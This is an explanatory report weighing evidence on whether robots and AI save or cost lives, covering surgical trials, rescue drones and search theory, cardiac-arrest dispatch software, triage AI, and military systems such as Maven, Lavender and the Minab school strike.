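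The LACC trial, which Pedro Ramirez and colleagues published in 2018, randomly assigned 631 women to open or minimally invasive removal of the womb and surrounding tissue. After four and a half years, 96.5% of the women in the open group were alive without a recurrence of cancer, compared with 86.0% in the minimally invasive group. In the final analysis, published in 2024, overall survival was 96.2% in the open group and 90.6% in the minimally invasive group, a difference of between five and six deaths for every 100 women.

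The trial provides little evidence about robots in particular, because only 15.6% of the women who had minimally invasive surgery (about 45) had a robot-assisted operation. In the other operations, surgeons held the instruments themselves. The suspected causes are also mostly unrelated to robots. The instrument surgeons use to move the womb, the gas they use to inflate the abdomen, or the way they open the vagina may spread cancer cells.

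But robotic surgery usually shares these steps. In an observational study, Alexander Melamed and colleagues (2018) examined the records of 2,461 American women with early cervical cancer. About four in five of the minimally invasive operations were robot-assisted. Death was again more common after minimally invasive surgery, with an estimated 9.1% of women dying within four years, compared with 5.3% after open surgery. The researchers matched women on many characteristics, but surgeons had chosen who got which operation, so this is weaker evidence than LACC.

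Later trials of robotic surgery for other cancers are more reassuring. In the British iROC trial (2022), surgeons removed the bladders of patients with cancer by robot-assisted or open surgery. After about 18 months, 14.3% of the robotic group and 14.7% of the open group had died. In the first 90 days, patients in the robotic group spent a median of 82 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 80 in the open group.

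In the Chinese REAL trial (2025) of 1,240 patients with rectal cancer, the cancer returned in or near the pelvis within three years in 1.6% of patients after robotic surgery and 4.0% after ordinary keyhole surgery. Overall survival did not clearly differ. Because both groups had minimally invasive operations, the trial isolates the robot's effect much better than LACC does. The robot may have helped surgeons work more precisely in the narrow pelvis.

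Results from bladder and rectal surgery don't show that robotic surgery is safe for cervical cancer, because the danger there may come from steps that those operations don't include. RACC, a trial led from Sweden that began in 2019, directly compares robotic with open surgery for cervical cancer. Its main outcome is survival without recurrence at five years.

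## Search, rescue and emergency response

Rescuers have to find and reach victims before anyone can treat them, and some rescuers die in the attempt. Machines can lower victims' risk of death by getting help to them sooner, and rescuers' exposure by going into dangerous places instead of them. Each benefit needs separate evidence, because a robot that finds no one may still have kept a firefighter out of a collapsing building.

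Rescuers can face severe danger. In the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, 135 rescuers died, 65 of them in confined spaces that flooded, according to Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University who has taken robots to disasters since 2001.

### The chance of finding someone

Search planners estimate the value of searching an area with a simple formula:

*chance of success = chance that the person is in the area × chance of detecting the person if they are there*

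Search theory comes from the Second World War, when B. O. Koopman worked on detecting submarines for the US Navy. According to *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory*, it applies equally to people lost on land, and searchers can't be sure of finding someone even when they search the right area.

Koopman measured how easily a sensor detects an object with a "sweep width", which depends on the sensor, the object and the surroundings. A thermal camera has a large sweep width for a person on cold, open ground and a small one for a person under trees. For a search along random tracks, he derived this formula, in which *e* is about 2.718:

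*chance of detection = 1 − e^(−coverage)*

*coverage = sweep width × distance travelled ÷ area*

A drone that flew 20 kilometres over each square kilometre would detect 90% of the people on an open hillside with a sweep width of 115 metres, but only 30% of the people in a wood with a sweep width of 18 metres.

Suppose a walker is missing, and the search coordinator estimates a 50% chance that they are in the wood, 30% that they are on the hillside and 20% that they are in the next valley. A crew on foot needs two hours to search any one of these places and has an 80% chance of finding the walker if they are there. The drone can search both the wood and the hillside in one hour. Its chance of finding the walker is 42% (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9), compared with 40% for the crew searching the wood, and it takes half the time.

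If the drone finds nothing, the coordinator should revise the odds. Woodward, in *Search for a Moving Target*, built this kind of revision into a mathematical model of searching, so that each unsuccessful look changes the odds for every location. For the wood, the calculation is:

*new chance = old chance × chance that the drone missed the walker there ÷ chance that the whole flight failed*

*0.5 × 0.7 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 60%*

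The walker is now more likely to be in the wood than before the flight, because the drone has nearly ruled out the hillside but not the wood. If the coordinator marks both places as "cleared" and sends the crew to the next valley, the crew walks away from the likeliest place:

| Plan | Time | Chance of finding the walker |
|---|---|---|
| Crew searches the wood, then the hillside | 4 hours | 64% |
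| Drone flies first, then crew searches the wood | 3 hours | 70% |
| Drone flies first, then crew searches the next valley | 3 hours | 58% |

The same drone can therefore help or hinder the search, depending on whether the coordinator knows how much it misses under trees. A map that shows only where the drone has flown does not include this information.

Flying over a wood again may not help much in finding a missing walker. If each flight had an independent 30% chance of detecting the walker, there would be a 66% chance that at least one of three flights would succeed. But if thick branches hide the walker from above, all three flights will probably fail for the same reason. A crew on the ground is a better check because branches overhead don't block its view.

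Planners can also misapply the formula itself. An article in the search-and-rescue publication Response criticises software that, after a failed search, lowers the estimated chance that the person is in the area and then multiplies this lower figure by the detection rate for the same search. The result looks like a chance of success but counts the search twice.

Speed matters in a search because people's chances of survival often fall rapidly with time, as the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) points out. Avalanche rescuers probing the snow with poles traditionally start with a coarse grid, which misses about a quarter of buried people but takes about a quarter as long as a fine one. A drone that misses many people can likewise save lives by searching quickly, provided that someone then searches the places where it performs badly.

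### Disaster robots and search drones

Murphy's book *Disaster Robotics* (2014) reviews 34 deployments of ground, air and marine robots between 2001 and 2013. The book provides much stronger evidence that robots can keep rescuers out of danger than that they find survivors. At the World Trade Center in 2001, small robots went into gaps in the rubble that people and dogs could not enter, and found human remains but no survivors.

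The robots' late arrival may be part of the reason. In an earlier review, Murphy found that responders typically began using a robot about a week after a disaster, but within about half a day if they already owned one. Most people trapped under rubble have died or been rescued within a week, so past deployments provide little evidence of what robots could do in the first few hours.

The benefit to rescuers is clearer at the Fukushima nuclear plant, where robots took radiation readings that would otherwise have exposed workers. In April 2011, robots entered the damaged reactor buildings and measured up to 57 millisieverts an hour. At that level, a worker would have reached Japan's emergency limit of 250 millisieverts in under four and a half hours.

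Field tests of drones that search for people have been more encouraging. David Schedl, Indrajit Kurmi and Oliver Bimber (2021) built a drone that combines thermal images from several positions, so that branches blur while a person on the ground stays visible. In 17 field experiments in forests, it found 38 of 42 hidden people. But the experiments did not compare the drone with a ground crew, and volunteers in a known patch of forest are easier to find than someone lost in an area that searchers have yet to identify.

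The drone manufacturer DJI and the European Emergency Number Association made such a comparison in 2018, in more than 50 trials in Ireland and Wales. They reported that teams with drones found people about three minutes sooner on average, but that teams without drones were somewhat more likely to find the person at all. The example of the wood has the same trade-off between speed and detection.

DJI has also published a count of more than 1,000 people whom drones have helped to rescue. Some of these rescues may well have depended on the drone, but the count doesn't show how many of the people a crew on foot would have found in time. It also doesn't show in how many searches a drone flew over someone and missed them.

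A drone can also make a rescue more dangerous. During the Texas floods of July 2025, a private drone in restricted airspace hit a search-and-rescue helicopter and forced it to land. The drone was not part of the rescue team, but the accident shows the danger of drones and rescue crews sharing airspace.

### Spotting people in drone images

Drones can collect pictures faster than people can look at them. Thomas Manzini, Murphy and colleagues (2025) report that drone teams at recent American disasters delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes of images a day, more than experts on the scene could reasonably interpret. During the responses to Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, their software assessed damage to 415 buildings in about 18 minutes. Faster assessments could help responders decide where to go first, but the researchers measured the software's speed and accuracy, not its effect on survival.

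To find a person in such images, a searcher must detect that something is there and then recognise it as the person they are looking for. The U.S. Coast Guard distinguishes these two steps, and its 1996 guide left recognition mostly to the human eye. Modern software can attempt both steps, but a rescuer usually still checks what it marks.

Sven Gotovac and colleagues (2020) tested this division of labour with Croatian mountain rescue experts, who examined pictures from simulated searches. The software found a larger share of the people in the pictures than an expert did. The experts were more accurate with pictures the software had already marked than with unmarked ones. The experiment supports using experts and software together, at least for images like those the software was trained on.

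Rescuers may stop examining the parts of a picture that software leaves unmarked, as radiologists did when software found nothing on a scan. Missing a person is much worse than dismissing a false mark, which takes a few seconds, because the coordinator may then treat the whole area as searched. The software should therefore be set to allow many false marks, but not so many that rescuers start to skip over them.

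In July 2025, software helped Italian mountain rescuers find Nicola Ivaldo, a climber who had been missing on Monviso for ten months. It picked out his red helmet in about 2,600 drone photographs of steep gullies. He had died long before, but the search spared rescuers from climbing every gully. The software found what earlier searches had missed, so using it on the first day of a search might save a life.

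### Drones that carry defibrillators

In a cardiac arrest, the ambulance service usually knows where the patient is but may arrive too late. An electric shock from a defibrillator can restore a normal heartbeat in some of these patients. The chance of survival falls by 7% to 10% for every minute without a shock, according to *Deployment, dispatch, and delivery* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 studies of drones that deliver defibrillators.

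In western Sweden, a drone takes off when a caller reports a suspected cardiac arrest. It flies itself to the address under a pilot's supervision, and the pilot lowers a defibrillator on a winch. The emergency services still send ambulances. Schierbeck, Nord and colleagues (2023), in *Drone delivery of automated external defibrillators compared with ambulance arrival*, followed every alert in the drones' area during an 11-month study:

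| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Alerts for a suspected cardiac arrest | 211 |
| Drone took off | 72 |
| Drone delivered a defibrillator | 58 |
| Drone arrived before the ambulance | 37 |
| Ambulance crew confirmed and treated a cardiac arrest | 18 |
| Bystander attached the drone's defibrillator | 6 |
| Defibrillator gave a shock | 2 |
| Patient was alive after 30 days | 1 |

The drone arrived before the ambulance in 67% of the 55 cases where the researchers could compare arrival times, by a median of 3 minutes 14 seconds. But it arrived first in only 18% of all alerts. Bad weather, closed air traffic control, cancelled calls and no-delivery zones kept most drones on the ground.

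The study can't show whether the survivor would have died without the drone. Schierbeck, Svensson and Claesson (2022) describe what is probably the same patient and think prompt chest compressions by an emergency physician also contributed to the good outcome. The ambulance arrived shortly after the shock.

By a rough calculation, the drones saved about half a life over the study (2 × 3.2 × 7% to 10%). This assumes that each of the two patients who received a shock got it about 3.2 minutes earlier, and that each minute saved adds 7 to 10 percentage points to the chance of survival. The true figure could be lower, because chest compressions slow the fall in a patient's chances. Drones could save considerably more lives if they could fly in worse weather and bystanders used the defibrillators more often.

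The Civil Protection Knowledge Network (2025) reports that the Swedish service has flown more than 390 missions since spring 2022 and delivered about 260 defibrillators. These figures show that the service operates routinely, but they do not measure how many lives it has saved.

Bystanders often don't use a defibrillator because nobody tells them to fetch it. Schierbeck, Nord and colleagues (2026), in *Dispatcher referral of bystanders to retrieve drone-delivered automated external defibrillators*, listened to recordings of 123 calls in which a drone had beaten the ambulance. In 62 of them, a bystander had started resuscitation. The researchers compared calls before and after the dispatch centres introduced a short online course, a practice defibrillator, written instructions at each desk, and a coordinator who could see the drone's position and remind the dispatcher about it:

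| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher told a bystander to fetch the defibrillator | 7 of 22 (32%) | 23 of 40 (58%) |
| Bystander attached it | 6 of 22 (27%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| It gave a shock | 2 of 22 | 2 of 40 |

The drone and its defibrillator stayed the same, so the improvement probably came from the people, although publicity about the drones may also have helped. Better coordination didn't lead to more shocks, but the numbers are very small. A shock can also help only if the patient's heart has a suitable rhythm.

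The dispatcher may sometimes be right not to mention the drone, because a bystander who is alone with the patient must stop chest compressions to fetch the defibrillator it delivers. The researchers say it is unclear whether continuing compressions or fetching the defibrillator matters more. Dispatchers sent someone to fetch it much more often when several people were present.

The benefit also depends on how quickly local ambulances arrive. Cheng and colleagues cite a simulation in rural Sweden in which drones took a median of 5 minutes 21 seconds to arrive, compared with 22 minutes for ambulances. In a Danish city, real drones took 4 minutes 47 seconds, while ambulances took 3 minutes 25 seconds. A drone service might therefore save lives in the countryside but make no difference in a city. Fourteen of the 18 studies in the review were simulations, and the review found only one documented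 survivor who had been shocked with a drone-delivered defibrillator.

### Software that listens to emergency calls

A drone or an ambulance can't help in time if the dispatcher doesn't realise that the patient's heart has stopped. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a 2025 review, dispatchers fail to recognise up to a quarter of cardiac arrests during the first call. They then miss the chance to coach the caller through chest compressions.

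In Copenhagen, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that listens to each call and calculates the chance of a cardiac arrest every second. When the software suspected one, the trial randomly determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. The main analysis covered 654 calls about confirmed arrests:

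| | With alerts | Without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 of 318 (93.1%) | 304 of 336 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher gave instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Yet the software detected 85.0% of the 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests in the calls it processed, while the dispatchers recognised 77.5%. When dispatchers could see the alerts, the alerts appeared about 20 seconds before they recognised the arrest. When the alerts were hidden, the gap was about 22 seconds, so seeing an alert hardly made dispatchers any quicker.

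False alerts are one likely reason. Only 17.8% of the software's alerts were for a real cardiac arrest, compared with 55.8% of the cases that dispatchers themselves suspected. Dispatchers may have learned to doubt the alerts, as people do with alarms that are usually false. The researchers concluded that dispatchers didn't comply with the alerts, but the trial didn't establish why.

The alerts also had few chances to help. They could not help with arrests that the software missed, which the trial left out, and dispatchers without alerts recognised all but 32 of their 336 flagged arrests. Even if dispatchers had followed every alert, recognition could not have improved by the ten percentage points that the researchers had planned the trial to detect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in recognition runs from about two points worse with alerts to seven points better, so the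 trial doesn't prove that the alerts were useless.

The result illustrates interdependence, because the software could save someone only if it detected a cardiac arrest that the dispatcher had missed, the dispatcher believed the alert, and the caller then started compressions. Detecting more arrests would improve only the first of these steps. Fewer false alerts might make dispatchers more willing to act, and showing them which words triggered an alert might help them judge it quickly.

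The software could also send an ambulance without waiting for the dispatcher to agree. Blomberg and colleagues estimated that acting on every alert would have identified 54 more cardiac arrests but added 1,519 emergency responses, 2.7% more than usual, or about 28 for each additional arrest. This could be worthwhile in a city with spare ambulances, but where ambulances are scarce, a false alarm could delay help for someone else. The dispatcher would still have to persuade the caller to start chest compressions.

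### Would medics let AI decide whom to treat first?

Triage is deciding whom to treat first when there are more casualties than medics can treat at once. AI could help if it made these decisions faster than an overloaded medic, but only if medics were willing to let it make them.

The Pentagon's DARPA has studied that willingness in a programme called In the Moment. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, says it aims to develop algorithms for battlefield triage that share important decision-making attributes with people whom others trust. The programme focuses on choices with no agreed right answer, such as whether to treat a victim before their attacker, or a soldier from one's own unit before a stranger with similar injuries.

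*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, tested 64 American military medical staff. The study measured each person's priorities, then showed them decisions by AI systems that matched those priorities to different degrees. When participants had to choose between an AI that matched their priorities and a standard one, they delegated to the matching AI 85% of the time.

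That is a strong preference, but a forced choice doesn't show that participants would have delegated to either system if they could have made the decision themselves. Matching priorities also correlated only modestly with trust, at about 0.22, accounting for roughly 5% of the variation in participants' trust ratings.

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran related trials with DARPA in October 2025, at barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes the design but gives no results. Participants made decisions about simulated casualties, first on a desktop and then in virtual reality. They then reviewed decisions by a "medic" whose priorities either matched or differed from theirs, and said whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. This kept a general dislike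 of machines from affecting their answers, but the trials can't show whether people would delegate to a medic they knew was an AI.

Dstl suggests that more confidence in delegating could save lives, because teams could triage and treat larger groups more quickly. This is plausible, but the extra speed would help only if the AI's decisions are good enough, which neither the American nor the British trials tested. Suppose one AI shares a medic's preference for treating their own unit first and saves 14 of 20 casualties, while another treats the most urgent cases first and saves 16. The medic may prefer to delegate to the first AI, which would result in two more deaths.

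People can also be willing to follow an untrustworthy machine, as they were with the evacuation robot that had just led them to the wrong room. To find out whether delegation saves lives, researchers would need casualties whose condition worsens realistically without treatment. They could simulate these casualties, without endangering anyone, and compare deaths when medics triage alone, when they check the AI's decisions, and when they delegate to it. The answer would depend on how realistic the simulated injuries were.

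Researchers can check an AI's medical predictions against real records. In *Validation of the Field AI Triage Algorithm in Special Operations Surgical Teams*, Lagazzi, Brady and colleagues (2026) tested whether an algorithm could predict who would need a blood transfusion or surgery from information such as vital signs and visible injuries. They used data on 391 patients from 37 mass-casualty events in 2017 and 2019, and concluded that the algorithm could predict these needs.

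These predictions are more relevant to survival than a medic's willingness to delegate, because a team short of blood needs to know who will require it. But the algorithm predicted what surgeons did, which could include unnecessary operations, because surgeons in these teams sometimes opened a patient's abdomen just to look for injuries. The researchers used only past records, with no medics acting on the algorithm's advice, and plan to test it next with ambulance crews, in trauma bays and in intensive care.

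## Military operations and whose risk changes

In war, unlike in a rescue, the two sides are not trying to keep the same people alive. A machine that protects one army's soldiers may be used to kill the other's, often with civilians near the target. An army's own losses can fall while civilian deaths rise, so each needs separate evidence. Researchers can't use casualty figures to decide how to count the deaths of enemy soldiers, which are usually the purpose of an attack.

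### Bomb-disposal robots

Soldiers benefit most clearly when a robot approaches a bomb for them. In 1972, Lieutenant Colonel Peter Miller of the British Army devised the Wheelbarrow, a remote-controlled vehicle for dealing with car bombs in Northern Ireland, where technicians had been dying defusing bombs by hand. By a widely repeated count, explosions destroyed more than 400 of these machines between 1972 and 1978.

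The number of technicians' lives saved was probably well below the 400 Wheelbarrows lost, though it could still be large. Technicians working by hand might have waited longer, or let some bombs explode, rather than take risks that were acceptable only for a robot.

According to the Pentagon's 2011 plan for unmanned systems, ground robots had taken part in more than 125,000 missions in Iraq and Afghanistan by September 2010, and bomb-disposal teams had used them to find and defeat more than 11,000 homemade bombs. If one in 100 of those bombs would otherwise have killed a technician, the robots saved about 110 lives. The one-in-100 rate is a guess, because nobody ran similar missions without robots for comparison.

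It is much clearer that the robot reduces the technician's risk than by how much. The operator works from behind cover, and if the robot breaks down, the technician is usually no worse off than before robots were available.

### Supply and evacuation robots in Ukraine

By 2025, small attack drones had made the last few kilometres to the Ukrainian front so dangerous that trucks and ambulances often could not get through. Ukrainian units increasingly used remotely controlled ground vehicles instead to carry ammunition, food and water forward and bring wounded soldiers back, while the operator sat in a shelter some distance away.

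Official claims for these vehicles are very large. In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months, and that they had saved lives as many times. This treats every mission as a death avoided, but most supply trips by people don't end in a death, even on a dangerous road. A better estimate would use this formula:

*deaths avoided = missions that people would otherwise have made × people per mission × chance of death per person*

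If soldiers would otherwise have made half of the robots' 22,000 trips, in pairs, and each soldier had a 1% chance of dying on each trip, the robots saved about 220 lives. If the chance was 0.1%, they saved about 22. Ukraine has not published the figures needed to choose between these estimates, and it has an interest in presenting its robots as a success. Even the lower estimate would be a real benefit, but neither estimate subtracts any soldiers who died while launching, repairing or recovering the vehicles.

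Sometimes a wounded soldier can be evacuated only by robot. In November 2025, Ukraine's 1st Separate Medical Battalion reported that an armoured robot called Maul had brought back a wounded soldier stranded for 33 days, after six failed attempts. The battalion said the robot travelled 64 kilometres, more than half of them on a wheel damaged by a mine. The battalion was reporting its own success, and failed evacuations receive less publicity.

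For a wounded soldier, a robot can also be more dangerous than a crewed ambulance. Nobody on board can stop bleeding or clear an airway, and the vehicle may get stuck or lose its radio signal. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of dying in an ambulance and each of its two crew members has a 5% chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.2. If the patient travels alone on a robot and has a 15% chance of dying, the expected number falls to 0.15, but the patient's risk rises by half.

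Robots could also prolong soldiers' exposure. Some Ukrainian infantry have spent months in forward positions because leaving on foot was so dangerous. A robot that brings food and ammunition keeps them alive but also makes it easier for a commander to leave them there. Counting safe deliveries would measure the benefit but not the added time in danger.

### Arkin's case for machines without fear or anger

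Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known argument that machines could also protect civilians. He argued in his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and a 2010 paper, *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, that armed robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers. He did not claim that they would be perfect or that existing robots were good enough.

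Arkin's main reason is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier who sees someone reach into a coat may fire first because waiting could be fatal, but an army can risk losing a robot by having it wait. A robot also has no anger or desire for revenge. He adds that people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect. He also argues that a robot working beside soldiers could report their crimes.

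Arkin drew on a US Army survey of soldiers and Marines in Iraq in 2006. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians by unnecessarily hitting or kicking them or damaging their property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report this as those with low levels. The survey supports Arkin's view that anger makes soldiers behave worse, but it doesn't show how many unlawful killings robots could prevent, because hitting someone is much more common than killing them.

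Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, objected that robots could not reliably tell civilians from fighters. Software has become much better at recognising objects since then, but recognising a rifle doesn't show whether the farmer carrying it is a combatant. Arkin accepts that robot weapons must meet a high standard before militaries use them, and has supported a moratorium rather than a permanent ban.

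The crews of remotely piloted drones are in no physical danger. Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for the US military, examined classified data on air strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011 and found that drone strikes were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. He thought gaps in the drone crews' training might be partly responsible. Other researchers can't check the data, and drones may have attacked different kinds of targets, but the finding suggests that removing crews' fear for their own lives isn't enough to protect civilians.

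### When safer attacks lead to more attacks

Another objection, from Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, is that leaders may attack more often if they can do so without risking their own soldiers, which would leave civilians bearing more of the danger. Arkin has replied that this is true of any technology that gives one side an advantage. That is a fair answer to someone who objects only to robots, but robots could still lead to extra deaths even if other weapons do too.

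Arkin's argument is about the chance of a fatal error per decision in the formula for expected deaths, and the objection is about the number of decisions. Both can be right, and extra attacks may even save civilians if they replace deadlier ones, such as an artillery barrage.

Figures from Somalia illustrate the problem. In December 2017, the US military introduced software there from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find people and vehicles in drone video. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the results of an investigation by Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, and The Intercept:

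| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

If deaths per strike had stayed the same, the additional strikes would have raised total deaths from 25 to about 60. More frequent strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

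It is unclear whether Maven caused the increase, because shortly before its introduction President Donald Trump had loosened the rules for strikes by designating part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so researchers can't compare strikes with and without it. The figures still weaken the claim that better detection protects civilians, because any benefit was too small to see.

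Better detection can endanger people who would otherwise have gone unnoticed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a US raid in Syria in October 2019 on the hideout of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his account. If he is right, the detection led to an attack on civilians.

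### The Air Force's DASH experiments

Software can also help plan attacks once someone has chosen a target. The US Air Force tested this in 2025 in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Military staff worked with and without AI tools on simulated problems, such as which aircraft and weapons to send.

The Air Force reported that in one experiment the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams of people alone. Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force warned that some of the AI's plans in the experiments were not completely viable. The Air Force reported that in a later experiment 97% of the plans from the best software were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. People took about 19 minutes, and the software was up to 90% faster.

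That comparison favours the software because it sets the best program against typical human performance. The Air Force was also reporting on its own project.

Even if the figures are right, the software could produce more bad plans than people do by producing many more plans overall. If people produce 100 plans and 52 are bad, and the software produces 3,000 and 3% are bad, the software has produced 90 bad plans, compared with 52. The higher number matters only if staff can't identify the bad plans before someone carries them out.

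DASH didn't measure deaths, because nobody fired a weapon and a valid plan can still kill the wrong people. Such a plan can send the right aircraft, on time and with enough fuel and the right bomb, to the wrong building and kill the family that lives there. To estimate deaths, the Air Force would need to deliberately put errors in the target information and count how often each team noticed them.

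Faster planning could reduce civilian deaths if staff used the saved time to check targets, but it could increase them if commanders used it to attack more targets.

### The Lavender allegations

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Israel's military had used the time in the second way in Gaza. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender that rated how likely people were to belong to an armed group. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war.

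According to the officers, the military approved widespread use of Lavender's lists after checking a sample and finding them about 90% accurate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. This check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man marked by mistake, such as a police officer, an aid worker or a militant's relative.

At 90% accuracy, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would have been marked by mistake. Not all of them would have died, because the military did not attack everyone on the list. Reviewing the whole list would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds a name and 37,000 hours at an hour a name, so a careful review would have needed far more analysts or far fewer targets.

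The officers also alleged that early in the war the army permitted the killing of 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on one junior militant, often at home. If that is true, ten attacks on militants whom Lavender had correctly identified could have killed 150 or 200 civilians. More accurate software would not have prevented those deaths, because people had set the limit that allowed them.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to check independently that each target complied with international law and the military's own rules. It also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

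The officers' accounts agree on many points, but nobody outside the military appears to have examined Lavender or its records. The accounts are serious allegations by people who say they took part, but they don't measure how many civilians died because of the software.

### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, US missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children.

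The most detailed account comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former US officials. Some described an internal inquiry whose report the Pentagon has not released. The Free Press Journal summarizes Bloomberg's findings at length. Parts of Bloomberg's account may be wrong if the officials are mistaken or protecting themselves.

The school's site had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and the main US target database still listed it as an IRGC facility. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. Satellite images from 2018 show bright paint and a football field. The school also had its own website, according to a Reuters investigation cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026).

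The label may have been old partly because few analysts were studying Iran's navy. The New York Times (2026) reported that the navy, a main target of the war, had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had focused more on Iran's missiles.

According to officials, people had several chances to catch the mistake:

| Chance to catch it | What happened |
|---|---|
| Analyst's note on changes at the site, 2019 | It stayed in a system with no connection to the main target database |
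| Later reviews of the building | Nobody updated the database |
| Warnings that target intelligence was out of date | Senior commanders bypassed them |
| Review by a civilian-harm specialist | Nobody carried one out, and the rules did not require it |
| Maven Smart System | It did not flag the old label, although some staff expected it to |

The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, grew out of Project Maven. It combines more than 150 sources of data and helps staff select targets, cutting some work from hours to minutes. The US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and officials told Bloomberg that the rush had left less time for checks. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, said these were mostly planned targets in a war the US had chosen to start, unlike an emergency in which troops must respond to an attack.

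Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff by about 90%. The team at US Central Command, which ran the operation, shrank from ten people to one. If each review took half an hour, one person would need 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks, to check 1,000 targets, while ten people would need a little more than a week.

Some software apparently warned that target information was old, and people overrode it, which complicates the account that staff simply trusted a machine too much. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports for CNN that commanders ignored warnings about old intelligence for "expediency", according to two sources. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform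 for developing targets, but doesn't name it as Maven. If the same warning appeared on hundreds of targets, commanders may have learned to ignore it, much as nurses can learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false.

Several of the five checks at Minab relied on the same database, and anyone who expected Maven to catch old information had less reason to look for it. That made the checks more likely to fail together than independent ones. Five independent checks, each with an even chance of catching the mistake, would all miss it only about 3% of the time. Adding Maven may have weakened the human checks without adding another check.

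### What AI contributed

Officials say that Maven processed the site along with many others, and that the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day. According to Zee News, there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided by itself to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that people made the final decisions about what to attack.

The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is less clear. The Decoder says that Claude was part of Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest. Nobody has published evidence that Claude selected the school or moved it up the target list.

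Two further claims are inferences about what would otherwise have happened. The first is that staff would have checked the site more carefully if they had trusted Maven less. Officials familiar with the inquiry believe that some staff relied on it too heavily. The second is that, without AI, the US would have attacked fewer targets and so might have spared the school. This is plausible, since Maven made the pace possible, but a military can also rush through a long list of targets without AI.

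Outdated intelligence caused such mistakes long before Maven. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had misidentified the building and military databases did not have the embassy's new address. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that reliance on outdated imagery was common and called the Minab strike a failure of basic targeting standards. Former military officials told Semafor that the people who had maintained the old data were to blame, rather than AI.

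Palantir says that others are responsible for the data going into Maven and for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the mistake. That may accurately describe its contract, but a team can fail because its members disagree about who is doing a job, even if each does the job it was given. Hindustan Times reported that after the strike, Palantir added tools to recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people might have missed. These tools could help if commanders don't bypass them too.

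The lack of emotion that Arkin counts as an advantage of machines would not have helped much at Minab. As far as anyone has reported, no one fired in fear or anger, and a machine relying on the same database would have attacked the same building. A person or program that compared the building's label in the database with a recent photograph, and had the authority to stop the strike, might have saved the children.

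### The death toll and the unreleased report

Counts of the dead at Minab differ. The most detailed count, which the city's general prosecutor announced in April, includes 73 boys, 47 girls and 26 teachers (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*).

| Source | Total killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 pupils |
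| UN and Iranian officials, in Military Times | At least 168 | More than 100 under 12 |
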